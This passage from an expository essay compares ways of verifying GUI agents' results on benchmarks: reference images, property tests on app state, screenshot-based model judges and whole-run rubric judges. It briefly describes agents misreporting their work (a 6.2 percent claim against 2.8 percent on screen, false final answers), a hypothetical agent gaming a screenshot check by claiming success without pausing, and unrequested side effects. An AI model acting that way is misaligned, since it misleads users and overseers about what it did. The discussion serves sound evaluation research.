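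The agents still matched or beat the best expert run in 8 of the 13 ad-hoc tasks. They could have found more correct clips than were counted, because the archive contains only what earlier competitors submitted, and an agent that searches differently will find different clips. Leaving unmatched answers unjudged is fairer than counting them as failures. But a benchmark that reports a success rate needs a verdict on every run, so it would have to use a judge or accept the false rejections.

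Drawings would need too many references. To reject the circle without a rectangle, the tolerance must stay below 1.7 percent, and a correct drawing exceeds that if it is shifted by little more than 2 pixels from its reference. The centre of a circle of radius 100 can lie anywhere in a square about 195 pixels wide. Covering every position would take more than 2,000 references for just one size of circle and one shape of rectangle. Ten sizes and ten shapes would take roughly 200,000. Many acceptable drawings would still fail, because a line drawn by dragging across a screen can easily wobble by more than 2 pixels.

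For the two-second event in a video, 60 references cover every correct frame, and a program can extract them in moments. They solve the camera-cut problem, but a frame from an identical replay would still pass. The author has to mark where the event begins and ends anyway, so a check that can read the player's position doesn't need the images.

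## The case for programs that test the required properties

When a task has too many correct results to store as reference images, its author can write a property test, a program that checks for the features every correct result must have. Designers who favour property tests agree that a single reference image rejects too much good work, but they want to keep its main advantages: repeatable verdicts that need no language model and that anyone can inspect.

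### Testing the state instead of the picture

AndroidWorld needs property tests even for tasks with one correct result. Its 116 tasks are templates, and a program fills in random names, dates and files at the start of each run, which gives millions of possible goals. Nobody could store a reference image for each, so Rawles and colleagues write one test per template and give it the same random values as the goal. In one task, the agent must create a playlist of specific files in a set order in the media player VLC. The set-up program adds other files as distractors. The test reads the playlist from VLC's database and compares it with the required list, so the result doesn't depend on the steps the agent took or how the app looks.

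Revision has improved property tests for websites. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks in WebArena. The original tests often searched the agent's answer for expected text. The new ones compare values by type, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month, and they check the site's stored data when a task changes something. These changes reduced false rejections by about 11 percent for the one agent tested. The audit also removed some false acceptances. ServiceNow, the software company that publishes the new version, gives an example in its guide *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*. An agent opens the right page but never retrieves the data the task asked for. The original test passed this run because it checked only the page.

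The new version relies partly on a network trace, a record of the requests that the browser sent to the site. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, this is more stable than inspecting the page's structure, as the original did, which fails when a site changes its design. But a request is part of the agent's route to the result, and even a deterministic program can reject correct work if it tests the route. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that works through a site's programming interface and never sends the browser request that the new test requires. For tasks that change the site, the researchers therefore went back to WebArena's older tests of the resulting state.

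Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, apply property tests to 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a program reads the state through whichever channel is most reliable, such as a database, a saved file or D-Bus, a system that Linux programs use to exchange messages. The average task has 6.9 separate checks, and the agent's reward is the share that pass:

R = N_pass / N_total

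An agent that passes six of seven checks gets a reward of 0.86, but the task counts as a success only if all seven pass. GPT-5.4 averaged a reward of 88.4 percent but completed 68.3 percent of the tasks. Because the checks depend only on the final state, Wei and colleagues could also use them for an agent that types commands instead of clicking. On 343 tasks that suited both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.2 percent by typing commands and 73.0 percent through the screen.

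A test can also look for changes that the agent should not have made. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduce Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunding an order or changing a hotel booking. After each run, a program compares the database with the required final state and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. If an agent refunds the right order but also alters another customer's record, it fails. Thirty tasks add yes-or-no criteria for the agent's final message, for example that it must include a required disclosure. The verdict is a product:

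V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the whole run fails if any check fails. Different sequences of actions can still pass if they lead to the same correct records.

### A time range for the video task

In the surfer example, the author has marked seconds 130 to 134 as the time when the surfer stands. After the run, the test reads from the player which video is open, whether it is paused, and its position t in seconds. It accepts the run if the right video is paused and

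130 ≤ t ≤ 134

A camera cut doesn't affect the result because the test checks only whether the playback position is within a stored range. A pause during a later replay fails because its position is outside that range. If the task also accepts the replay, the author stores a second range, and a pause in either range passes.

Many Linux media players use D-Bus to report their position and whether they are paused. If a player reports only its position, the test can read it twice, a second apart, and treat an unchanged position as a pause.

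Most of the remaining error comes from the annotation. One person may mark the start of standing at 130.0 seconds and another at 130.4, a difference of 12 frames at 30 frames a second. Whoever writes the test can accept any pause that either person would accept, or choose an event with a clearer beginning. The player's reported position may also differ slightly from that of the frame on screen. A margin of 0.1 seconds at each end would allow for a difference of three frames.

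### Measuring the drawing

For the Joplin task, suppose that the app stores the coordinates of each shape. Let c be the centre of the circle, r its radius, and p₁ to p₄ the corners of the rectangle in order. A corner is on the circle if its distance from the centre equals the radius, so the test requires, for each corner,

| |pᵢ − c| − r | ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. With a radius of 100 pixels, a corner 80 pixels to the right of the centre and 60 above it is at a distance of √(80² + 60²) = 100, and passes. A corner at (80, 75) is at a distance of √12,025, or about 109.7, and misses the circle by about 9.7 pixels.

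A tolerance of 5 pixels is reasonable if the lines are 5 pixels wide, because two such lines still touch when their centres are 5 pixels apart. With this tolerance, every accepted corner at least touches the circle, and the corner at (80, 75) fails.

The distance test alone is not enough, because four points on a circle don't have to form a rectangle. For example, the points (100, 0), (0, 100), (−100, 0) and (60, −80), measured in pixels from the centre, are all 100 pixels away from it but form a lopsided quadrilateral. Four corners on a circle form a rectangle if and only if the two diagonals have the same midpoint, so the program can compute both midpoints and require them to be close together. In the lopsided shape they are about 32 pixels apart. The program also needs a minimum side length, or it would accept a line traced back and forth across the circle as a rectangle of zero width.

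Together, these tests correctly pass or fail all four canvases that the pixel comparison ranked wrongly. The drawing shifted 50 pixels to the right passes because the distances from its centre to its corners stay the same. The rectangle on its side also passes because its corners, at (60, 80) instead of (80, 60), are still 100 pixels from the centre. The blank canvas and the circle without a rectangle both fail because there are no corners to measure. Grading should follow Thinkingbox's rule that every check must pass, since scoring by the share of checks passed would give the lone circle partial credit.

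Checking freehand shapes requires more decisions. A circle traced with a finger has no single radius, so the program has to fit a circle to the stroke and limit how far the stroke may stray from it. It also needs limits on the gap between the stroke's two ends and on how much the rectangle's sides may bend. The wording of the task doesn't specify these limits. A designer can set them by collecting drawings, asking people which ones they would accept, and choosing values that reproduce most of those verdicts.

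### When only pixels are available

If the app exposes only a picture, the program has to find the shapes before it can measure them. The Hough transform is a standard technique for this. For a given radius, the program takes each dark pixel and adds one to the count of every point at that distance from it, since any of those points could be the centre of a circle passing through the pixel. All the pixels of a real circle add to the count at its centre, which therefore ends up far higher than the count at any other point. The program repeats this for a range of radii and keeps the centre and radius with the highest count. A similar method finds the four straight lines, and the corners are the points where neighbouring lines cross. The program then applies the same distance and midpoint tests as before.

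This adds another source of error. The votes for a shaky circle spread over several centres, and a round toolbar button may collect more votes than the drawing. If the program fails to find a circle that a person would see, it rejects correct work even though its geometry calculations are right. The designer should crop the picture to the canvas and test the shape-finding step on real drawings before relying on it.

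For the video, text recognition can read the time from the player's controls, if they are visible. Many players show only whole seconds, so 2:10 covers every position from 130 to just under 131 seconds. If the surfer stands up at 130.4 seconds, the displayed time isn't precise enough to determine whether the pause was correct. The program could also search the video file for the frame on the screen and use that frame's time, but identical footage in a replay would produce two matches.

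### A house, or signs of a house

Kim and Ryu (2025), in *DrawingBench*, test drawing with 250 prompts, from "Draw a red circle in the center of the canvas" to a detailed landscape. The model never sees the canvas. It writes a list of mouse movements and clicks, and a program carries them out in a simple drawing app. Another program then applies those of eight criteria that the task specifies:

- use of the required tools
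- use of the required colours
- a minimum number of strokes
- a minimum share of the canvas covered
- a maximum number of actions
- position
- size
- placement in the corners

The score is

Score = criteria met / total criteria − penalties + bonus

The penalties range from 0.05 for using too many actions to 0.3 for a badly formed command, and the bonus depends on coverage and efficiency. An appendix gives a different formula, a weighted average with no penalties or bonus, so the published description doesn't make clear exactly how drawings were scored.

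Kim and Ryu define a perfect result as a score of at least 0.9. They report that 76.8 percent of results were perfect on the first attempt and 92.8 percent after a second. Between attempts, the scoring program tells the model which criteria it missed and may even give the screen coordinates of the tool it should have selected. The higher figure therefore partly measures how well models follow these corrections.

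One of the medium prompts is "Draw a house with a triangular roof and rectangular body". Suppose an agent uses the right tools and colours and makes enough strokes, but draws the triangle in the top left corner of the canvas and the rectangle in the bottom right. Coverage is still high, because the program measures the smallest box that contains everything drawn, and that box is nearly the whole canvas. A single diagonal line from corner to corner would have 100 percent coverage. The position constraints that Kim and Ryu list can require an element to be in the centre, in one quarter of the canvas or in the corners, but none of them requires the roof to be on top of the body.

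The criteria can also reject a valid drawing of a house. In one of the paper's examples, the house has a body 250 pixels wide and a roof that fits it exactly. The box around this house covers about 13 percent of the canvas, below the typical minimum of 20 to 30 percent that Kim and Ryu give. The tool requirement is also unreliable. Some models drew a red circle with the pen and lost credit for not selecting the circle tool, although the prompt doesn't mention a tool and the paper's own example of a red circle uses the pen.

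Tools, stroke counts and coverage are therefore only signs that an agent may have drawn a house. They probably correlate with success among agents that are trying to draw one, but an agent can meet these criteria with a drawing that isn't a house, and some drawings of houses will fail them. A colour named in the prompt is different because it is part of the task, so a red circle is wrong if the prompt asks for a blue one. Kim and Ryu acknowledge that people might accept, or even prefer, some drawings that break the criteria, and they suggest adding human evaluation.

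A better test would use the stroke coordinates to look for a four-sided shape with a triangle whose base lies along its top edge. It would accept the example house and reject the separated shapes. But many people draw a roof that overhangs the walls, so the test would have to allow a wider base. A house drawn in perspective would need another rule. The house prompt names the two parts of the house, but for a landscape with hills, trees, sun and clouds, the test's author would have to define what makes a shape a tree.

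DrawingBench's results also vary with how much the prompt specifies. After feedback, models had perfect scores on all the "hard" tasks, such as drawing four identical squares in the four corners, but on only 92.8 percent of the "medium" ones. Kim and Ryu attribute this to the number of explicit constraints, which averaged 4.2 in hard tasks and 2.8 in medium ones, and conclude that clear instructions matter more than complexity. A high score is also stronger evidence of a correct drawing on the hard tasks, because number, size and position almost fully define a drawing such as four squares in four corners.

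### Testing the tests

A property test is software, so it can contain mistakes. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a careful way of finding them. Its benchmark has 231 goals on three websites, each in six designs from different periods of the web, and a program checks the agent's written answer. The correct answer is the same in every design, so one test covers all six. For each goal, an annotator writes a test together with three correct answers and three plausible wrong ones. A critic then tries to invent answers that the test would misjudge. The finished test must also reject the correct answers to other goals. Language models did most of the drafting and criticism, and Ishmam and Marino reviewed the flagged cases.

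Ishmam and Marino argue that these tests are cheap and exactly repeatable, and report that the tests agreed with a model judge, GPT-5.1, on 99.87 percent of runs by a strong agent. That agent had received human-edited plans and nearly always succeeded. The judge accepted 757 of its 768 runs, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with the judge at least 98.6 percent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the tests rarely reject correct answers, but weaker evidence that they catch wrong ones. The invented wrong answers provide some further evidence that they do.

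The tasks also suit this kind of check because most answers are names, numbers or lists. Ishmam and Marino attribute their model judge's high agreement with people to low ambiguity and subjectivity. For shopping tasks, the site issues a confirmation code when an order is complete and the agent must report it, so a program can check the action by comparing strings. A drawing has no such code, so the 99.87 percent doesn't apply to the Joplin task. Even with text, an overly strict match can reject a correct answer, which is why *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) includes a human review of every failed run.

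Another way to find mistakes in a test program is to run it on the final states that agents leave behind. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a test program from the task's instruction and the state before the run. The study used 30 file and folder tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark with expert-written tests. The model also invented 141 final states, some correct and some wrong in small ways, and the programs agreed with the experts' tests on all of them. On 122 states that agents actually left behind, the programs agreed with the experts' tests on 113. They wrongly accepted 3 of 75 failures (4 percent) and wrongly rejected 6 of 47 successes (about 13 percent). Agents end up in states that a test's writer didn't imagine, so invented examples can make a test look more accurate than it is.

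VeriEvolve then revises a program that has accepted a bad result:

1. It compares the wrongly accepted state with a state in which a stronger agent did the task correctly.
2. It picks a difference that matters according to the instruction, such as a missing file.
3. It creates two new states, one that has the fault and one that doesn't but is otherwise the same.
4. It changes the test program to tell them apart, and keeps the change only if the program still gives the right verdict on every earlier example.

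This revision removed all three false acceptances. But the researchers used the experts' tests to find them, and a designer without such tests would need people or some other independent check. The revision also starts only from false acceptances, so it doesn't check for the more common false rejections.

Wei and colleagues repair OpenComputer's test programs in a similar way, by comparing each program's verdict with a model's reading of the run. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 simple tasks. In 76 of these the program was at fault, even though the programs had already passed their own tests. The procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and the revised programs agreed with people on 113 of 120 runs. A model helps find the faults, but the final programs run without one and apply the same checks to every agent.

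### What property tests cost

Every task, or at least every template, needs its own specification. Li, Yuksel and colleagues cite an estimate of several hours of expert work for each MCPMark task and its test. A program that runs still needs review. Six volunteers who reviewed AndroidWorld's tasks during development found more than 30 bugs. Models can now write much of the code, as OpenComputer and VeriEvolve show, so much of the work shifts from writing tests to checking whether they are right.

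The program also needs access that an ordinary user doesn't have. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) classes AndroidWorld's checks as privileged because they inspect the device's internal state through a developer tool. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone, which leaves out many of the apps people use most. Even access to a database may not be enough. The VeriEvolve study left out 3 of 21 database tasks because the available data didn't show whether the agent had succeeded.

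Some properties are hard to write down even with full access. Wei and colleagues give the example of an arrow between two boxes in Draw.io, a diagram editor. The file lists the boxes and the arrow, but a program may not be able to determine whether the arrow appears to connect them as intended. They found 17 tasks with at least one such criterion and excluded them from the benchmark. The number is small, but OpenComputer's task generation process already favours outcomes that a program can inspect. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of skill at layout or drawing, where the excluded tasks are concentrated.

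A designer can also split the checking between a program and language models. In one test that the researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote for language models, the model must write a web page that draws a triangle with WebGL, a browser graphics system. A program checks that the code doesn't contain "THREE.", the prefix of a popular graphics library. One model then describes a screenshot of the page, and another judges whether the description mentions a triangle.

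## The case for a model that judges the final screenshot against the goal

A person can usually tell whether a drawing shows a rectangle inside a circle without a reference image or any measurements. Goal-based judging uses a vision-language model to make this kind of judgment from the task's wording and a screenshot of the final state. Nobody has to list the correct results or write a program for each task, and the judge doesn't need access to the app's files or internal state. It can also assess results that are hard to check with a property test, such as a landscape with hills and trees, or an arrow that must appear to connect two boxes.

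Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, tested judges of this kind on websites and phones. The judge received the instruction, a list of the agent's actions and the last screenshot. On 120 phone tasks, the verdicts of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, matched people's on 90.6 percent of runs. On WebArena, they matched the results of the benchmark's own test programs on 80.6 percent, but a later audit found mistakes in those programs that may have caused some of the disagreements. The open model QWen-VL-chat reached 70.2 percent agreement on phones and 68.0 percent on WebArena.

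The phone tasks came from a dataset of human demonstrations, which researchers normally use as references. Pan and colleagues reviewed a sample of the demonstrations and found that about 36 percent had failed, for instance because the person stopped early or did a different task. A judge that works from the goal isn't affected by such mistakes.

### VenusBench-Mobile's seven judges

Gong and colleagues, who work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, built this method into VenusBench-Mobile. The benchmark has 149 tasks in 27 open-source Android apps and runs on AndroidWorld's software. Test programs judge 59 of the tasks. The other 90 require visual recognition or an understanding of language, and a model judges them: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It works with seven different prompts, which the paper numbers as separate judges:

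| Judge | What it decides | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a short answer gives the right fact | Stored answer |
| 2 | Whether an explanation of an app covers most of the key points | Stored answer |
| 3 | Whether the agent refused an impossible request for the right reason | Stored answer |
| 4 | Whether the agent left the right page open | Reference image |
| 5 | Whether a video task is done | Goal only |
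| 6 | Whether a drawing task is done | Goal only |
| 7 | Whether an image-editing task is done | Goal only |

A model is useful even when the test has a stored answer. If that answer is "Pro Expense", Judge 1 accepts "Expense" but rejects a reply that also names two other apps. Judge 3 covers impossible requests, such as changing a timer app's theme to black when the app has no black theme, and rejects any claim to have made the change.

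Gong and colleagues use no reference image for the last three kinds of task because each has many correct results. This argument is weaker for editing, where every agent starts from the same picture. Two correct results of circling a banana differ only in the line around it, and a program given the banana's outline could check that the line encloses it. But somebody would have to outline the objects in every picture.

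### Video, drawing and editing

Judge 5 handles tasks such as finding a video that fits a description or pausing one at a particular moment. It receives the goal and the final screenshot, with instructions to check the screen against the goal and consider "whether the main intent is fulfilled" and whether the key elements are present. In the published example, the user wants to watch a local video about water sports and asks the agent not to exit afterwards. The judge passes a screenshot of the player showing water sports and fails one of a list of videos.

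Judge 6 receives the goal of a drawing task and a screenshot of the final canvas. Its prompt lists three aspects to consider:

- the shapes and objects in the drawing
- colours and details, such as whether a letter is upper or lower case
- whether the drawing is complete and has the right number of items

For the Joplin task, the accepted example shows a circle with a correctly inscribed rectangle, while the rejected one has the two shapes in the wrong positions relative to each other. Relative position is the hardest part of this task. Gong and colleagues include it when they describe what the judge should verify, but the prompt's list omits it, so the judge has to take the requirement from the goal, which states it explicitly.

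Judge 7 also receives the goal and the final canvas, but its prompt is stricter. An erased area "must be pure white", and the judge must reject the result if any part of the object remains. When the task is to circle something, the circle must be clearly visible and enclose only the right object. In the example, the agent has to open a picture of fruit in a drawing app and circle the banana with a red pen. The judge accepts the picture if the agent circled only the banana and rejects it if the agent circled all the fruit.

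These rules are in effect property tests written in prose, and like other property tests they can fail in cases their author didn't foresee. If the picture has a grey background, an agent might paint over the object in matching grey, which breaks the rule even though many people would call it the better result. An entirely white canvas satisfies the rule, since the erased area is white and nothing remains of the object. The prompt includes only the final canvas, so the judge would have to infer from the goal that the rest of the picture should still be there. Adding the original picture would help, and it wouldn't lead the judge to reject correct edits, because it shows the starting point rather than one particular correct result.

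### Four successes in 81 runs

Drawing and editing belong to a category that Gong and colleagues call visual GUI manipulation. Their paper, from February 2026, gives these success rates:

| Agent | Visual manipulation | All 149 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 11.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 11.1% | 26.9% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 0% | 15.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 11.1% | 12.8% |
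| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 0% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0% | 8.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 6.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 11.1% | 6.7% |

In the first two rows, the larger model chooses each action and UI-Venus-72B finds the right place on the screen.

The percentages imply that the category has nine tasks, so each agent at 11.1 percent succeeded once and the other five never did. That makes four successes in 81 runs, or 4.9 percent. The paper reports an average of 4.2 percent, which matches the result without MAI-UI-8B (three successes in 72 runs). The reported averages for other categories also match the agents' scores only if that agent is left out.

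Such low scores may be due more to the agents' limited controls than to the judge. The agents can drag only in a straight line, so to draw a circle they have to find a shape tool or join many short strokes. Circling a banana is difficult for the same reason.

For the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gong and colleagues dropped MAI-UI-8B from the table and added two agents. Seed 2.0 scored 11.1 percent on visual manipulation and Kimi K2.5 scored zero, and the average over all ten agents was 4.4 percent. The same team at Ant Group published the newest results in September, in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). The team's larger model, UI-Venus-2-27B, completed 48.7 percent of the 149 tasks and the smaller one 46.5 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The results table gives only these totals, so it is unclear whether the improvement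 extends to drawing. It also has no VenusBench-Mobile score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that it lists for another phone benchmark.

### What one screenshot leaves out

Gong and colleagues word their tasks so that the final screen shows as much as possible. For example, the user asks the agent to leave the canvas on the screen or not to exit the video. Without such a request, an agent could draw the right shapes, save them and return to the home screen, and the screenshot given to the judge would not show the drawing.

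*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several desktop programs, reports that its model judge rejected successful work when the agent minimised or switched the window after reaching the required state. The judge also accepted failures when an action seemed to have worked but another window hid the actual state.

Keeping the result on the screen doesn't help if no still image could show whether the agent succeeded. For example, if the task is to pause a video while the surfer is standing, an agent could leave the video playing and still pass because the benchmark happened to take its screenshot at such a moment. If the surfer stands for four seconds of a three-minute video and the run ends at a random time, the probability of this is about 2 percent. But an agent that waits for the surfer to stand and then reports success without pausing would pass much more often, if the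 benchmark takes the screenshot promptly. For the water-sports task, whether the video is playing doesn't matter.

A test program could read from the player whether the video is paused, while the model judges from the screenshot whether the surfer is standing. This would remove the main weakness of the screenshot, and nobody would have to mark in advance the seconds when the surfer is standing. If the goal were to pause when the surfer *first* stands up, the program would still need a time range to rule out replays.

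The final canvas also doesn't show how the agent made the drawing. The Joplin task requires drawing the circle first and then the rectangle, but the finished drawing looks the same in either order. Few users would mind the wrong order, but users would mind if the agent had deleted another note along the way, which the canvas wouldn't show either.

In their preliminary tests, Pan and colleagues found that earlier screenshots didn't make the judge more accurate, probably because the models of 2024 handled long inputs poorly. Newer models seem to benefit from them. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone runs from six benchmarks and had two to four people label each run. They then tested several judging methods with five models. Three of the methods differ in how much of the run the judge sees, and their accuracy was as follows:

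| Judging model | Last screenshot and list of screen elements | The same, with a written summary of the steps | Up to 48 screenshots, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 87.2% | 86.0% |

With every model, the judge that saw only the final state was the least accurate of the three. The methods also used different prompts, so the difference in accuracy may not come only from the number of screenshots. Most of the runs were everyday phone tasks, whose results may not be visible at the end. Judging only the final state should reduce accuracy less for a drawing that stays on the screen.

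The Ant Group team similarly concludes in *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* that success labels based only on the final state are insufficient for open-ended tasks. The team now looks for evidence throughout the run when sorting its training examples, but does not use this method to calculate benchmark scores.

### Deciding what counts as success

Judge 5's prompt leaves the model to decide what "main intent" means. Suppose the agent pauses the right video, but the surfer still has one knee on the board. A lenient judge would accept the result because the surfer is nearly standing, a strict one would reject it, and the prompt could justify either verdict.

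People would also disagree about this frame. But whoever writes a property test decides once when standing begins and applies that decision to every agent, while a model judge decides again for every run. In return, the vaguer instruction makes the judge less likely to reject good work over a trivial difference.

A judging model may overlook a requirement. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judging model, there were 78 such runs, and in 71 of them the judges accepted a failure. The most common causes, with 27 runs each, were accepting partly finished work and ignoring a condition in the task, such as that a car park had to be the nearest one. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges rejected a success. VenusBench-Mobile uses a newer and smaller Qwen model, which may behave differently,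 but a prompt that emphasises the main intent could encourage the same leniency.

Clearer tasks would reduce these errors. Pan and colleagues examined errors made by judges based on GPT-4V and GPT-4, and attributed about 30 percent of them to ambiguity in the task or in what counted as success. The surfing task could specify that both feet must be on the board and both knees off it. A model can check this from the picture, and the rule still allows any camera angle.

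### Measuring by eye

For the Joplin task, a property test can calculate whether the corners are on the circle, but Judge 6 must estimate from the screenshot whether the lines meet. In the earlier example with a circle of radius 100 pixels, one corner was about 10 pixels off. VenusBench-Mobile's phone screen is 2,400 pixels tall. If a judge received the screenshot reduced to 600 pixels tall, the default limit in Wang and colleagues' own judge, the gap would shrink to about 2.5 pixels and be easy to miss.

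*EVIDENT* (2026) offers some evidence that models judge worse when they have to find the relevant details and reach a verdict in one step. It tests whether agents' results are supported by what appeared on their screens. The judge agreed with people 89 to 97 percent of the time when a separate step first extracted the relevant evidence from the screenshots, and 58 to 72 percent of the time when it judged the same runs from the raw screenshots. Those runs contained many screenshots, so the difference may be smaller for a single canvas.

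For a drawing, the model could similarly estimate the coordinates of the circle and the corners, and a program could then calculate the distances. The verdict would depend on how accurately the model locates points, which a designer can test on drawings with known coordinates.

How precise the judge must be depends on how good the agents are. An agent that can't draw a circle will fail by a wide margin, and any competent judge will notice. Precision becomes important once agents can draw a rectangle that almost fits. Even then, a user looking at the drawing on a phone would also judge it by eye, and may not care about a gap that only a program can find.

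### A judge that is also a contestant

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B is both VenusBench-Mobile's judge and one of the nine agents in its results. Wang and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the known biases of model judges. Judges 5 to 7 leave little opportunity for this bias because they receive only a screenshot, which contains none of the agent's writing. Judges 1 to 3 read the agent's words, but compare them with a stored answer. The scores also show no sign of favouritism, since the model marked none of its own attempts at visual manipulation as successful.

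Mistakes shared by the agent and the judge are a more serious concern. If the model wrongly identifies a corner as touching the circle, it will stop drawing too early as an agent, and the same error may lead it to accept the result as a judge. Such errors could also benefit other agents built on similar models. The two UI-Venus-2 models, which now have the highest reported scores, are both based on Qwen models.

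A poor agent can still be a good judge, because recognising an inscribed rectangle doesn't require the skill to draw one. The judge in *WindowsWorld* is a related model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, and its final verdicts on 100 tasks agreed with those of two people (kappa 0.83). But it judged desktop work and could use the history of the run, so the figure doesn't apply to a smaller model looking at one drawing. Using several unrelated models is a more direct safeguard. For its training data, the Ant Group team now has different models vote on each run, which *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* says reduces the bias of any single judge.

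Gong and colleagues checked every task by hand, including its set-up and its method of verification. This can catch a badly written prompt, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is right, and the paper gives no figure for the judge's agreement with people. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish such a figure alongside their scores. One person could look at the final canvases from all 81 visual manipulation runs in an afternoon and see whether any of the 77 that the judge rejected were correct.

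## The case for judging the whole run with a rubric

Researchers who favour judging the whole run agree that the goal is the right standard for an open-ended task, but think that one screenshot and one yes-or-no question aren't enough to judge whether the agent met it. They give the judge the screenshots and actions from the entire run. They also split the goal into a rubric of separate requirements, so that the judge has to rule on each one.

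The extra evidence shows several things that the final screenshot doesn't. For the Joplin task, the action log shows the order of the shapes and any deleted notes. For the video task, it shows whether the agent tapped the pause button. The same button also resumes playback, so a tap alone doesn't prove that the video is paused, but two later screenshots of the same frame would make a pause very likely.

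### Choosing which screenshots to read

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) tested an agent on 643 tasks across 15 live websites. Only 22.3 percent of the tasks had stable answers that could be listed in full. For the rest, the answer might change, as a flight price does, or there were too many correct answers to list. The judge, GPT-4V, therefore receives the task, the agent's answer and the last k screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. In one example, the agent had to find the nearest shop where a customer could collect an iPad cover. It answered "Apple Tower Theatre", and the judge could look for that name in the screenshots.

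Any choice of k is a compromise. Rosset and colleagues report a default of 30, so in a run with 47 screenshots the judge doesn't see the first 17, which might show the agent choosing the wrong dates. A larger k would include those screenshots but also add many irrelevant ones. Unlike the judge, the human evaluators in the study also saw the agent's actions.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, designed WebJudge to keep the important early screenshots without including all the others. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites. It works in three steps:

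1. A model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and gives a verdict.

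WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, so false claims in that answer can't affect its verdict, but it also can't check whether the agent passed on what it found. In a run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the agent opened the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list of maps. The run would look successful from the screenshots and actions alone.

### How the Universal Verifier works

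Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, built a more elaborate judge called the Universal Verifier. It reads the agent's answer but checks it against the screenshots. In outline, its steps are:

1. **Write the rubric.** A model turns the goal into separate criteria, each worth a number of points, without seeing the run.
2. **Score the text.** The model scores each criterion using only the written record of the agent's actions and claims.
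3. **Find the evidence.** The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, picks the most relevant few for each one and notes what they show.
4. **Correct the assumptions.** The model drops criteria that turned out not to apply and notes where the rubric's assumptions were wrong.
5. **Rescore.** The model scores the criteria again using the screenshots, which override anything the agent claimed.
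6. **Look for side effects.** The model searches the run for lasting changes that the user didn't request.
7. **Decide the outcome.** The model answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

In early versions, a single request produced both the rubric and the scores, and the model tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done. Writing the rubric first prevents this.

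Rating screenshots separately for each criterion keeps evidence from different parts of the run. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. A screenshot from the middle of the run scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for buying it, while the last screenshot scored 0 and 10. A judge that saw only the last screenshot could confirm that the agent was buying a face wash, but not that either magazine had recommended it.

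Scoring twice, first without the screenshots and then with them, helps expose unsupported claims. If the judging model sees the screenshots from the start, it may use them to fill in something the agent never established. A difference between the two scores shows where to look more closely. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on earlier results by 6.2 percent, but the figure on its screen was 2.8 percent.

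The search for side effects is separate because no rubric can list everything that might go wrong. For example, one agent only had to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, but it also added the part to the shopping cart. A rubric about delivery times and prices would miss this.

### Scoring the process

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

r = Σ earned pointsᵢ / Σ maximum pointsᵢ

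Both sums cover only the criteria that apply to the run. In a worked example from Rosset and colleagues, the user asks what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back on certain dates, and wants to be told if there are none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Run the specified flight search on AirAsia | 2 of 2 |
| Determine whether direct flights exist both ways | 7 of 7 |
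| Report the cost of a window seat, if direct flights exist | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 10 of 13 |

Direct flights did exist, so all three criteria applied and the score was 10/13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a success, so this run narrowly failed. If there had been no direct flights and the agent had correctly reported this, the last criterion would not have counted and the score would have been 9/9. If that criterion had still counted, the agent would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, losing points for not reporting a price that didn't exist.

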